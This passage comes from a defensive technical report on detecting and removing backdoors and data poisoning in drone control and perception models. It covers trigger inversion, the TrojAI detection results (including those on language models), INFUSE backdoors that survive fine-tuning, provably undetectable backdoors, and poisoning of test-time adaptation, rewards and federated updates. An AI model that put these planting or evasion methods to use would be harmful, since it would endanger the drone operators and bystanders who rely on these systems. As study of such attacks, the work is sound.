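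The test is also weak when the attacker has altered many similar records. If 900 images train the model to make the same error, removing one of them changes almost nothing, and each may look harmless on its own. Removing whole groups, such as everything from one supplier or one day, is more likely to show an effect and needs far fewer training runs. This is another reason to keep good provenance records.

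An influence test also needs a problem case to start from. To test for a backdoor, the owner must already have an input that contains the trigger, so the test is more useful for tracing a suspected backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

#### Trusted reference sets

An owner can keep a small set of examples that trusted staff collected and labelled and that suppliers never see. The owner can test finished models on this set, and can also compare new training data with it, as SAGE does.

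The size of a test set limits what the owner can learn from it. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen examples, the owner can be 95% confident that its error rate in similar conditions is below 1%. A targeted error that affects one landing in 500 could easily go undetected. A backdoor would go undetected with a test set of any size, unless some of the examples happened to contain the trigger.

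The owner can use trusted data to train a second, simpler model, with software from a separate source, and run it and the model being checked on many recorded flights. Nobody has to label these flights in advance, because people need to review only the cases where the models disagree. Many disagreements will be errors by the simpler model, which has seen less data. The comparison can also miss a backdoor if its trigger never appears in the recordings, and an attacker who plans to use the backdoor once has good reason to keep the trigger hidden until then.

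## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

An owner who buys a finished model may never see its training data, and then has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Watching for odd behaviour during ordinary flights reveals a backdoor only if its trigger happens to appear.

### How many test flights would be enough

Suppose that the trigger appears by chance in a share p of flights. The probability that n independent flights all miss it is

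$$(1-p)^n$$

If the trigger appears in 0.1% of flights, 1,000 test flights miss it about 37% of the time. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the owner needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

or about 3,000 flights. A fleet that makes 200 flights a day would need 15 days.

A backdoor may also fail to activate when its trigger is present. When Huang and colleagues tested older backdoor attacks on a wheeled robot, one of them succeeded in only 34.5% of trials. At that rate, the owner would need about 8,700 flights for the same chance of seeing a failure, and would still have to recognise that it wasn't just bad luck.

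These numbers apply to triggers that turn up at random. If an attacker chooses a trigger that never occurs in ordinary flying, no number of ordinary flights will reveal it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in a simulator. The report summarises TrojAI, a research programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A simulated wheeled vehicle had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered around it. When the objects took up a particular formation around the vehicle, it drove at the obstacle instead. Random movements did not trigger the backdoor, so a tester who let the objects wander could have watched for a long time without finding it.

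A simulator can run many more flights than a real fleet, but the model encounters only the objects and manoeuvres that someone has programmed. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that do not depend on the trigger appearing by chance.

### Reconstructing a trigger

One method, called trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's answers. The tester takes N clean images and searches for one pattern δ that makes the model give the same answer t for all of them:

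$$\min_\delta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

The first term is small when the pattern works, and the second grows with the pattern's size. The tester repeats the search for every possible answer. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the attacker may have built a shortcut to it.

A tester has little to compare when a landing-pad classifier has only two categories, and TrojAI's detectors tended to be less accurate on classifiers with few categories. Reese and colleagues add that the method assumes a small, consistent trigger, requires a lot of computation, and works poorly when several triggers lead to the same category.

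It can also find a pattern in a model that nobody has attacked. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural Trojans" and report that they caused false alarms throughout the programme. Such a false alarm is still useful to a drone's owner, because an outsider could exploit the flaw like a planted backdoor, but it isn't evidence either way about the supplier's honesty.

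### Why tests for classifiers fail on policies

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, but a policy that sets four continuous thrusts does not. Dividing each thrust into ten levels would give a tester 10,000 combinations to search, and many of them would be the right command in some situation.

The harm from a bad command also takes time to appear. A single slight left turn is harmless, but a drone that repeats it beside a wall can crash. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied games between two agents and observed that an agent's total reward drops noticeably several steps after someone activates its backdoor. They based their detector on this delayed drop, which a test of only the first action could miss.

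Memory lengthens the delay between the trigger and the wrong choice. In one TrojAI task, an agent passed the trigger in a corridor and chose wrongly later, once the trigger was out of sight. A tester who checked each moment separately would have seen nothing unusual in the scene where the agent went wrong.

#### Using lost reward as evidence

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector based on these differences. The detector needs the policy, a clean test environment, and the policy's value function, a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state or action. An attacker who plants a backdoor through false rewards also corrupts the value function, which learns to overrate the attacker's chosen action.

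The detector first searches for a change to the policy's input that leads to actions the value function rates highly. It penalises large or scattered changes, because known triggers of this kind are usually small and compact. It then runs the policy in the clean environment with and without the change, and compares the real rewards:

$$\varphi = \frac{\bar R_{\Delta} - \bar R}{R_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average total reward without the change, $\bar R_\Delta$ is the average with it, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference. The change should raise a clean policy's reward or leave it the same, but it should greatly lower the reward of a policy with a backdoor. The detector raises an alarm when φ is −0.9 or lower.

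Chen and colleagues tested BIRD in ten environments against three kinds of attack. They report nearly perfect detection, with a negligible number of missed backdoors, even though they chose a strict threshold to prevent false alarms. They designed the method for owners who have the resources to test or fine-tune a policy but not to train one from scratch.

The strict threshold suits backdoors that ruin the whole task. With the reward function of Eschmann and colleagues, steady hovering earns about 150 and hovering a metre off target earns about 50. If the largest possible difference were 250, a backdoor that moved the drone by a metre would give

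$$\varphi = \frac{50-150}{250} = -0.4$$

and the policy would pass. Yet a metre can be the distance between a landing pad and a wall. An owner worried about such errors would need a less strict threshold, and would then have to investigate more false alarms.

The owner may also lack the value function, since a drone needs only the policy to fly and the supplier may not deliver both. Eschmann and colleagues trained their final policy by imitation, which does not produce a value function. The owner could train a new one in a clean environment, but it would learn from untampered rewards and so would not assign an inflated value to the attacker's action.

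### Restricting what the policy can sense

Instead of looking for the trigger, an owner can try to remove it from the inputs. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, collect clean observations and find the directions in which these normally vary. In flight, a filter removes the part of each observation that points in any other direction. If the columns of U are the normal directions, and observations are measured from their average, the policy receives

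$$\tilde{x} = U U^{\top} x$$

Suppose a drone has two altimeters that always agree in clean data. The only normal direction is the one in which both readings rise or fall together. At 4 metres, the filter completely removes a trigger that changes the readings to 5 and 3, because it turns them back into 4 and 4. A trigger that changes both readings to 5 gets through unaltered, since 5 and 5 looks like an ordinary observation.

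The same filter would also hide a real fault. If one altimeter failed and read 3 while the other read 5, the policy would receive 4 and 4 and could not react to the disagreement. An owner who uses such a filter should leave the original readings available to the drone's fault detection.

Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered policy comes within ε of the best possible return, even in the presence of triggers, if the number of clean observations is of the order of

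$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where D is the number of inputs and γ is the discount. Leaving out the constant in the bound, a policy with 18 inputs, a discount of 0.99 and an acceptable loss of 10 out of a possible 100 would need 18 million observations. That is 50 hours of flight at 100 observations a second. For a camera image with 1.2 million inputs, the same calculation at 30 images a second gives about 1,300 years. The bound describes an amount that is sufficient in every case the theorem covers, so a filter can work with far less. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the method to software that controls radio networks, restored normal performance completely with only eight clean states.

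The guarantee depends on the trigger lying entirely outside the normal directions. It also requires a trusted place to collect clean data, a limit on the size of the altered observations, and a policy whose output doesn't change too abruptly with its input. The condition on the trigger is the easiest for an attacker to break. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) tested the filter in the Atari game Breakout. A filter that kept 20,000 directions stopped a simple trigger but let through one made to resemble normal game states. The vehicle formation in TrojAI would also be hard to filter out, because each object in it could appear in clean data.

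### Comparing internal activations

A trigger that looks ordinary in the input may still cause unusual activity inside the network. Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce while they process an input. If the tester has examples with and without the trigger, the simplest detector compares the average activations of the two groups:

$$s(h) = (\mu_{1}-\mu_{0})\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations for a new input, $\mu_1$ is the average of the activations for inputs with the trigger, and $\mu_0$ is the average for inputs without it. A high score means the new input's activations resemble those for inputs with the trigger.

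TrojAI's evaluators tried this on language models. They scored it by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best detector for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. However, testers must already know the trigger to build a detector, so this method can confirm a suspected backdoor but not search for an unknown one. The evaluators also used a technique that breaks activations into more interpretable features, hoping that one would correspond to the backdoor, but they could not conclude from the results that any did.

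Other detectors compare each new input with clean references only. One TrojAI team used such a detector, trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had backdoors. Its decisions on single images were right 81% of the time with one clean reference image and 90% with 300. At 30 images a second, a 10% error rate would mean three wrong decisions every second. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 108 false alarms an hour, so a drone would have to combine evidence from several images before it abandoned a landing.

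Waiting for more images adds delay, and Liu and colleagues point out that defences that run during operation have strict limits on delay. At 20 metres per second, a drone that waited for ten images would travel almost 7 metres before it reacted.

### Comparing models

A tester can also inspect the weights without running the model. This takes little computing, but two networks can do the same thing with their units in a different order. A single layer of 64 units, as in the policy of Hwangbo and colleagues, has about $10^{89}$ possible orders. Some detectors therefore sort the weights and then calculate statistics that a second model has learned to associate with backdoors. According to Reese and colleagues, this works best on small models when the tester has clean and poisoned examples for reference, and gets much worse as models grow.

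If a supplier fine-tuned a public network, the owner can subtract the public weights from the delivered ones and examine the differences. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect this way than in models trained from scratch. For a classifier like the one Ahmari and colleagues built, only the adjusted and added layers should differ, so any change in the earlier layers would need an explanation. The comparison can't reveal a backdoor already in the public network.

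Comparing behaviour with a second model helps only if the two have separate origins, since a shared pretrained network could give both the same backdoor. Requiring them to agree in flight can also cause aborted landings. If two landing-pad classifiers each make independent errors on 5% of approaches, they disagree on 9.5% of them, and a drone that landed only when both agreed would abort those landings.

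Comparing single actions is even less informative for policies, because two good policies can behave differently, as they did in Cart-Pole. It makes more sense to compare outcomes, such as whether both drones arrived and how close they came to obstacles.

When they had only one model to examine, some TrojAI teams trained several "student" networks to imitate it. They then tested whether the sizes of the students' weights differed from those of the suspect model in an unusual way. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for cases with little data.

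### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began in 2020 and covered many kinds of model. For each round, the evaluators trained clean models and models with backdoors, gave the research teams a labelled sample, and tested the teams' detectors on unseen models. The table shows the results most relevant to drones, with language models for comparison.

| Round | Type of model | ROC-AUC | Detectors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
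| Image classification, 2020 and 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.91 to 0.93 | Best trigger-inversion result in each of four rounds |
| Object detection, 2022 and 2023 | Detectors that draw boxes | 0.93 to 0.96 | One team's trigger inversion in two rounds |
| Randomized LavaWorld, 2023 | Policies in a grid of squares | 0.989 | Average of 19 |
| Colorful Memory, 2024 | Grid policies with memory | 0.947 | Average of 17 |
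| Safety Gymnasium, 2024 | Policies for a simulated wheeled vehicle | 0.950 | Average of 8 |
| LLM Instruct, 2024 | Language models | Below 0.6 | All that the teams submitted |

The averages for policies include only detectors that met a minimum score, so they overstate how well a typical detector did. An owner also can't tell from ROC-AUC how many mistakes to expect. The published breakdown by type of model implies that the qualifying detectors were right about 87% of the time on Colorful Memory and 90% on Safety Gymnasium, counting both missed backdoors and false alarms as mistakes.

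Some backdoors were much harder to find than these averages suggest. In Colorful Memory, only 5 of the 17 detectors gave the right answer for one model with a particular trigger pattern. In Safety Gymnasium, detection accuracy was 95% or 82% depending on the position of one object in the formation. Accuracy was also lower for policies that reached the target in at least 98.5% of runs, at 84% compared with 94% for the rest. This matters because owners are unlikely to buy a policy that often fails.

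An attacker might also escape detection by making the backdoor less reliable. The evaluators tested this on language models. On one set of 12 models, detectors that had been perfect on the original models gave widely varying results, the worst close to guessing. In another round, the median loss of ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Colorful Memory showed the opposite effect, with slightly lower accuracy on models whose backdoor always worked.

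Drone owners would also lack some of the help the teams had. Early rounds provided many labelled examples, and some later rounds provided one clean model and one poisoned one. An owner usually has one suspect policy and no poisoned examples. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the conditions of one round, and that methods for one kind of model often needed substantial work before they were useful on another.

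### Repairing a model

If a test finds a backdoor, the safest repair is to train a new model with clean data and clean software. When that is too expensive, or the original data is missing, the owner can try to remove the backdoor from the existing model. TrojAI scored such repairs on classifiers by a measure called fidelity:

$$F = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0} \times \frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

A is the attack success rate and C is accuracy on clean inputs, with 0 and 1 marking the values before and after the repair. If a repair reduces attack success from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%, F is about 0.85. A drone that still responds to the trigger in 9% of attempts is not safe, even though 0.85 may be a good score in a competition.

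Pruning removes units or weights that seem to serve the backdoor. In TrojAI's image-classification test, a simple version of pruning left the attack success rate at 24%. It also reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%, so pruning every model as a precaution could do considerable damage.

Fine-tuning continues training on clean data. A stronger variant, SEAM, trains the model on random labels until it loses both its task ability and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues consider SEAM promising but conclude that no current repair guarantees complete removal. For example, Vyas and colleagues' edited-weights attack survived two published cleaning methods.

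The natural approach for policies is to reconstruct the trigger and retrain the policy to ignore it. Chen and colleagues tried this with BIRD and found that the policy often learned to ignore only the reconstruction and still responded to the real trigger. So they also reset some of the units that the reconstructed trigger activated, expecting that the real one used many of the same units.

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) compared several repairs on game-playing policies. Ordinary retraining hardly changed the average score in Breakout, but reduced the score in Pong from 16.9 to 7.1. In normal Breakout, a policy repaired with BIRD averaged 478 points, compared with 445 for the original policy. With the trigger present, the repaired policy averaged 404. A repaired model may have lost abilities unrelated to the backdoor, so an owner should repeat the full set of flight tests after any repair.

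#### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a downloaded model for their own task and might hope that this removes any backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on vision-language-action models in *Inject Once Survive Later*. Fine-tuning changed some parts of these models 100 to 1,000 times less than others, and their attack, INFUSE, placed a backdoor only in the parts that barely changed. The trigger was an ordinary household object. After planting the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a customer would.

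| Test after clean fine-tuning | Earlier attack (BadVLA) | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulated tasks | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulated tasks | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulated tasks | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| Real robot arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The percentages measure how much the trigger reduced the robot's success at its task, with a deduction if the backdoor also harmed normal performance. They don't show how often the robot carried out a specific action the attacker wanted. On the real arm, a clean model completed only 29.3% of its tasks, while the backdoored model completed 28.3% without the trigger and about 5% with it. The trigger's effect was large, but someone watching a few trials could easily have blamed the failures on the robot's usual unreliability.

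How well the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended on its location in the model. When Zhou and colleagues spread it across the whole model, the score after fine-tuning on the first set of tasks fell from 95.3% to 42.2%. When they put it in the parts that fine-tuning changes most, the score was 10.8%. Heavy image compression, added noise and a procedure that reset up to 20% of the model's modules all left the INFUSE score above 87%.

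Nobody has shown that INFUSE works on a drone, but the way developers build drone models could make it possible. For example, the earlier layers of Ahmari and colleagues' classifier came unchanged from a public network. Any backdoor in those layers would have remained, although it might have stopped working if the later layers learned to use their output differently. An owner who fine-tunes a public network should first check the downloaded weights against the original developer's published hash, and should not rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

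### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor from any practical test, if certain standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

The first construction works for any classifier. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input and changes the classifier's answer when the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the clean version. A tester who can read the model's internal structure might still notice the check.

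The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the complete weights and the training data. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof covers only particular types of simple network, not every model a drone might carry.

The result rules out a general test that could certify any model from any supplier. Some backdoors are still detectable, and TrojAI's detectors found many.

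Both proofs assume that the attacker trains the model, so neither construction applies if the owner trains it using trusted software, computers and random numbers. A dishonest data supplier could still poison the images, but the proofs do not show that poisoned data alone can produce an undetectable backdoor.

Filtering inputs can also help, since it doesn't require knowing whether a backdoor exists. A basic digital signature becomes invalid if a single bit changes, so camera noise or a small random change to each image would probably disable a trigger based on one, unless the attacker designed it to tolerate errors. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that mitigation may be practical even where perfect detection is not. But noise that destroys a signature may leave other triggers intact, as it did with INFUSE.

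### What a passed test means

How much a passed test should reassure an assessor depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand. Let q be that probability, d the share of backdoors that the test detects, and f its false-alarm rate. The probability that a model has a backdoor despite passing is

$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model from an unknown supplier has a backdoor, and uses a test with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A pass reduces the chance to about 1.2%. If the test detects only half of the backdoors that this attacker might use, the chance after a pass is still about 5.5%. If it detects only 5% of them, the same as its false-alarm rate, the chance stays at 10%.

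The detection rate is the hardest of these numbers to know, because researchers measure it on backdoors they planted themselves. A second test helps most if it works differently from the first. Two independent tests that each miss 10% of backdoors would together miss 1%, but two versions of trigger inversion may both fail on a trigger that is a manoeuvre rather than a small pattern. When TrojAI's evaluators combined detectors, combinations from different teams did better than those from a single team, though their reliability on further unseen models varied.

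An assessor can reasonably state that a particular file showed no sign of the kinds of backdoor the tests cover, and give the tests' known error rates and the flight conditions. None of these tests can establish that the file is free of backdoors. The statement should include the file's hash and refer to the version that runs on the drone. It no longer applies after any update to the model, including the owner's own fine-tuning.

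## Protecting models that keep learning after deployment

A drone that learns in flight no longer carries the model its owner tested. Each update produces a new version that may start making decisions a fraction of a second later. The owner therefore has to control what the drone learns from and how much each update can change the model.

Outsiders can influence what a deployed drone learns in three ways. Nobody labels a drone's images during a flight, so the model may train on its own predictions, which anyone can change by altering the scene. The drone may also learn from rewards or operator corrections, which outsiders can falsify. It may also receive updates learned by other drones in the fleet, and a compromised drone can send a harmful update.

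### How a model's own mistakes train it

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts itself to the unlabelled data it receives. One simple method treats the model's most likely prediction as the correct label and trains on it. TENT, a widely studied alternative, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident.

Suppose that a landing-pad classifier gives each image a score z, and estimates the probability that the pad is clear as

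$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If p is above one half, the model labels the pad "clear" and trains on that label. If training adjusts only a constant term in the score, one update with step size η changes the score to

$$z' = z + \eta\,(1-p)$$

A person is lying on the pad, but the model wrongly gives the image a score of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% probability that the pad is clear. With η at 0.5, three updates on the same scene raise the probability to 60%, 65% and 69%. After ten updates it is 83%. At 30 updates a second, those ten updates take a third of a second.

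The mistake is now harder to correct. At the start, a change in the image that lowered the score by a little over 0.2 would have reversed the decision. After ten updates, the change would have to lower the score by more than 1.6. The error also affects other images, because the constant term is part of every score. A different pad that used to score −1, a 27% probability of being clear, now scores 0.42 and passes as clear. An attacker only has to push the first score over the threshold, because the updates then move it further in the same direction. A first score of −0.2 would have moved the other way.

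Object trackers have another loop of this kind, because the position a tracker reports in one frame determines where it searches in the next. *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptation method for drones that switch between visible and thermal cameras. The method shifts the network's internal map of the image by a known distance and trains the network to shift its answer by the same distance, rather than using the tracker's own boxes as labels. It also trains the network to find the target's stored position in the previous frame, and skips the update if the tracker's response is spread over many locations.

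Xiao and colleagues evaluated the method on drone footage without an attacker. Their checks measure whether the tracker is consistent and confident, not whether it is following the right object. A tracker that had settled on FlyTrap's umbrella could pass all of them. Its output would shift with the image, and its stored position would also be on the umbrella. The tracker also remained confident in the frames where FlyTrap succeeded.

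Adaptation does not always help, even without an attacker. *AdaptFly* (2025), a paper on drone perception, notes that some adaptation methods that work for classifying images bring little improvement, or even do harm, when used to label every pixel. An owner should therefore measure how much adaptation helps before accepting the risk.

### Poisoning experiments on test-time adaptation

Adaptation methods often process images in batches, where each image can affect the results for the others. Many networks subtract the batch average from each internal value. If 19 images have an average value of 2 and an attacker adds one with a value of 42, the average rises to 4. A legitimate image with a value of 3 goes from above average to below average, so the network may classify it differently even though the attacker changed neither that image nor the trained weights.

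Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to demonstrate an attack of this kind. Later studies varied what the attacker knows:

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker controls | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current weights and the other images in the batch | 5% of the batch | A chosen image got the attacker's label in over 92% of attempts |
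| Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* | Original weights and the answers to its own queries | Part of the image stream | TENT's error rose from 20% to 74% |
| Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* | Current weights and the other images, but not their true labels | 20% of the batch | TENT's error rose from 20% to 38% |
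| Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* | Original weights | Part of the batch | About 90% of images with a trigger got the attacker's label |

All four studies used standard photo datasets with artificial corruption, and none used a drone. The error rates in the second and third rows come from CIFAR10-C, a dataset with ten categories, and cover only images the attacker had not altered.

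Su and colleagues' attack relies on extraction. The model changes too often for the attacker to know its current weights, so the attacker trains a copy on the model's outputs and keeps updating that copy. Poisoned images designed using the copy worked almost as well as those designed using the model itself.

Nguyen and Nguyen produced backdoor-like behavior in a model that nobody had tampered with, so checking the stored model file before take-off would not reveal the attack. The attack works when the attacker's images and the triggered images are in the same batch. Images without the trigger received a normal-looking mix of answers, so an operator watching the overall results would notice little.

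A batch that mixes an attacker's images with other people's resembles the input to a server that adapts to images from many drones or customers. An attacker targeting a single drone would have to work through its camera, using physical objects rather than exact pixel changes, so these success rates may not apply. Wu and colleagues also point out that methods that adapt to each image independently avoid the risk within batches, although they usually perform worse.

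#### Which protections worked

Su and colleagues added protections one at a time to a simple method that, like TENT, makes the model more confident. They used two attacks, one with images that left the model uncertain and one with images that made it confidently wrong. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR10-C.

| Protection | Error with "uncertain" images | Error with "confidently wrong" images |
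|---|---|---|
| No protection | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip images the model is unsure about | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Also require the same answer for altered copies of an image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also learn from a slowly changing average of the weights | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| Only reset random weights to their original values | 50.7% | 29.7% |

The original model, without adaptation, made errors on 43.8% of these images. When an attacker was present, unprotected adaptation therefore produced more errors than no adaptation, while the first three protections brought the error rate far below 43.8%. Random resetting helped on its own but added nothing to the other three.

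The slow average of the model's weights kept 99.9% of its old value at each step. One bad update would hardly move it, but 1,000 in a row would move it 63% of the way towards the attacker's weights, which would take 33 seconds on a drone that updated 30 times a second. The average therefore protects well against brief interference, but less well against an attacker who can stay in view.

Rifat and colleagues are more pessimistic and describe existing defences as almost ineffective. Their altered images caused about as much uncertainty as ordinary ones, so filtering out uncertain images didn't stop the attack. TENT's error was 25% when the attacker altered 5% of each batch and 48% when the attacker altered 40%. Relying more on averages from the original training data reduced the error only from 38% to 34% at the strongest setting they tested, and it also limits how much the model can learn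 from new images.

The two results are compatible because Rifat and colleagues did not test methods that use a slow average of the weights, and their attacker could see the other images in the batch. Su and colleagues argue that assuming this access exaggerates the risk, because the attacker can then tailor the poison to those images without corrupting what the model learns. A drone's owner should still test for both immediate errors and lasting corruption, since a wrong answer during one batch can cause a crash even if the model recovers.

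### False rewards and corrections

A drone that continues reinforcement learning in flight must calculate its own rewards, usually from its estimated position and speed. An attacker who distorts those estimates can therefore falsify a reward without access to the software that calculates it. The reward function of Eschmann and colleagues subtracts the distance to the target in metres, so a satellite-navigation error of 3 metres could change the reward by up to 3 at every step. As with the poisoned braking records described earlier, the policy might learn to select the wrong action. Recalculating the reward from the flight log would not expose the error, because the logged positions would be false too.

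The closest robot experiment was run in a simulator. Duckietown, a platform of small self-driving robots for teaching and research, describes work by Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir on a robot that used PPO to learn to follow a lane. After they tampered with its rewards, it learned to drive against the direction of the road. They left tests on the physical robot for later.

Attackers can also choose when to interfere. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which concerns a radio network, the attacker reverses or shrinks rewards only when the learning controller is doing well. This requires knowing how the controller learns and how its environment behaves. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies policies that adapt without changing their weights, by using a record of recent experience as input. The attacker corrupts the rewards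 at a set fraction of time steps. Freezing such a policy's weights would not protect it, because the false rewards in its record would still affect its decisions.

#### Operators who give bad feedback

Some robots learn from people who compare two recorded attempts and say which was better. If a dishonest operator always chooses the worse one, a system that trusts everyone equally learns from those answers as well. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person k a trust value $\alpha_k$, which the system learns together with the reward R. The probability that person k prefers attempt i to attempt j is

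$$P_k(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k\,(R_i - R_j)}}$$

Suppose attempt i earns 2 points more than attempt j. A person with a trust value of 1 will prefer i 88% of the time, one with a value of 0 will choose at random, and one with a value of −1 will prefer i only 12% of the time. The system can reverse the answers of someone who consistently lies and learn from them.

But reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether most people are honest and a few are lying, or the other way round. The method therefore assumes an honest majority. In artificial tests that met this condition, it chose the right direction about 99% of the time. It also worked in four simulated robot-control tasks, where performance collapsed under a standard method that trusted everyone equally.

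The method gives each person only one trust value, so an operator who lies about only one location would probably keep a high one. It also works only if it can identify who gave each answer. Someone who sends false corrections over an unauthenticated control link would appear to be the real operator, so an owner who lets a drone learn from corrections should at least turn on message signing.

Theoretical work offers guarantees under stricter assumptions. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each honest answer before deciding whether to reverse it, but the method requires a known maximum number of reversals, which a drone's owner usually doesn't have. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies robustness against an attacker who adjusts the poison as the model learns, and includes tests on reward learning for language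 models rather than robots.

Recordings of operators flying by remote control can also poison the next version of a model. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers developers who train a world model, a learned simulator, on robot recordings and then use it to generate more training data. The poisoned recordings look safe, and a policy trained directly on them behaves safely. The dangerous behaviour appears only in policies trained on the generated data, so an owner needs to check that data as well as the recordings.

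### Poisoned updates from other drones

*From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025) describes the usual cycle of federated learning in a drone swarm: the drones upload their parameters after a fixed number of training episodes, and an aggregator, such as a ground station, averages them and sends the average back. If drone i wants to change the shared parameters by $\Delta_i$, then N drones together produce

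$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i$$

Suppose that nine drones report a change of 0.1 to one parameter, and a compromised drone reports −5. The mean is

$$\frac{9\times 0.1 - 5}{10} = -0.41$$

so a single drone has reversed the direction of learning. The median is still 0.1. Rules that limit the influence of extreme reports in this way are known as robust aggregation.

#### A test with ten simulated drones

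In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks*, Jedrzejczak, Walther and colleagues (2026) compared several aggregation rules on a small network that detects false satellite signals. They divided recordings from a single receiver among ten simulated drones, two of which were compromised. The compromised drones relabelled some altered spoofed signals as genuine to plant a backdoor, then tripled the size of their updates.

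Even without an attack, the detector accepted 64% of spoofed signals that contained the trigger. The table shows how much the attack raised that figure under each rule.

| Rule | How it works | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-weighted mean | Gives more weight to drones that report higher accuracy | 30.4 |
| Mean | Counts all updates equally | 24.2 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values | 7.9 |
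| FLTrust | Compares each update's direction with one from trusted data | 7.9 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 6.5 |
| Krum | Selects the update closest to its neighbours | 3.3 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several such updates | 0.6 |
| Behavioural probing with median | Tests each submitted model on altered examples from trusted data | −2.7 |

The accuracy-weighted rule did worst, and the compromised drones had reported 99% accuracy to gain influence. An aggregator should measure each drone's accuracy instead of relying on the figure the drone reports.

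Multi-Krum did well partly because the researchers had configured it for two attackers. With three attackers the increase was 16 points, and with four it was 28. Behavioural probing does not require this setting, but it assumes that most drones are honest. It stayed within about 3 points of the unattacked detector with up to four attackers. It took 39 milliseconds per round with ten drones and 139 with forty, compared with 1 millisecond for the mean with ten.

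The detector was too weak to rely on in flight, since it caught only 53% of ordinary spoofed signals even without an attack. The comparison is therefore evidence about the aggregation rules, but it does not demonstrate a working defence against spoofing.

#### Small coordinated changes

Attackers can shift the median without reporting extreme values. Suppose seven honest drones report 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and three compromised drones all report 0.04. Every report is within the honest range, but the median falls from 0.10 to 0.07. After 100 such rounds, the parameter would be 3 units too low. In practice, honest drones might partly correct the shift, because they would train from the altered parameters in the next round.

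#### Drones that see different places

An unusual update can also come from a drone that hasn't been compromised. In the first example, the drone that reported −5 might be the only one that had flown over snow. The median would then discard the fleet's only information about snow. If the aggregator accepted such differences, attackers could more easily get malicious updates accepted too.

Jedrzejczak and colleagues measured this effect by giving each simulated drone a different proportion of spoofed signals. When the proportion ranged from 19% to 59%, their method identified the compromised drones in 8% of cases, compared with 100% when all drones had similar data. With a range of 12% to 72%, it never identified them. The median then provided most of the remaining protection, and the attack's effect rose to 10 points. Comparing drones that fly in similar places might reduce the problem, but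 smaller groups are easier for attackers to dominate.

#### When honest drones are missing

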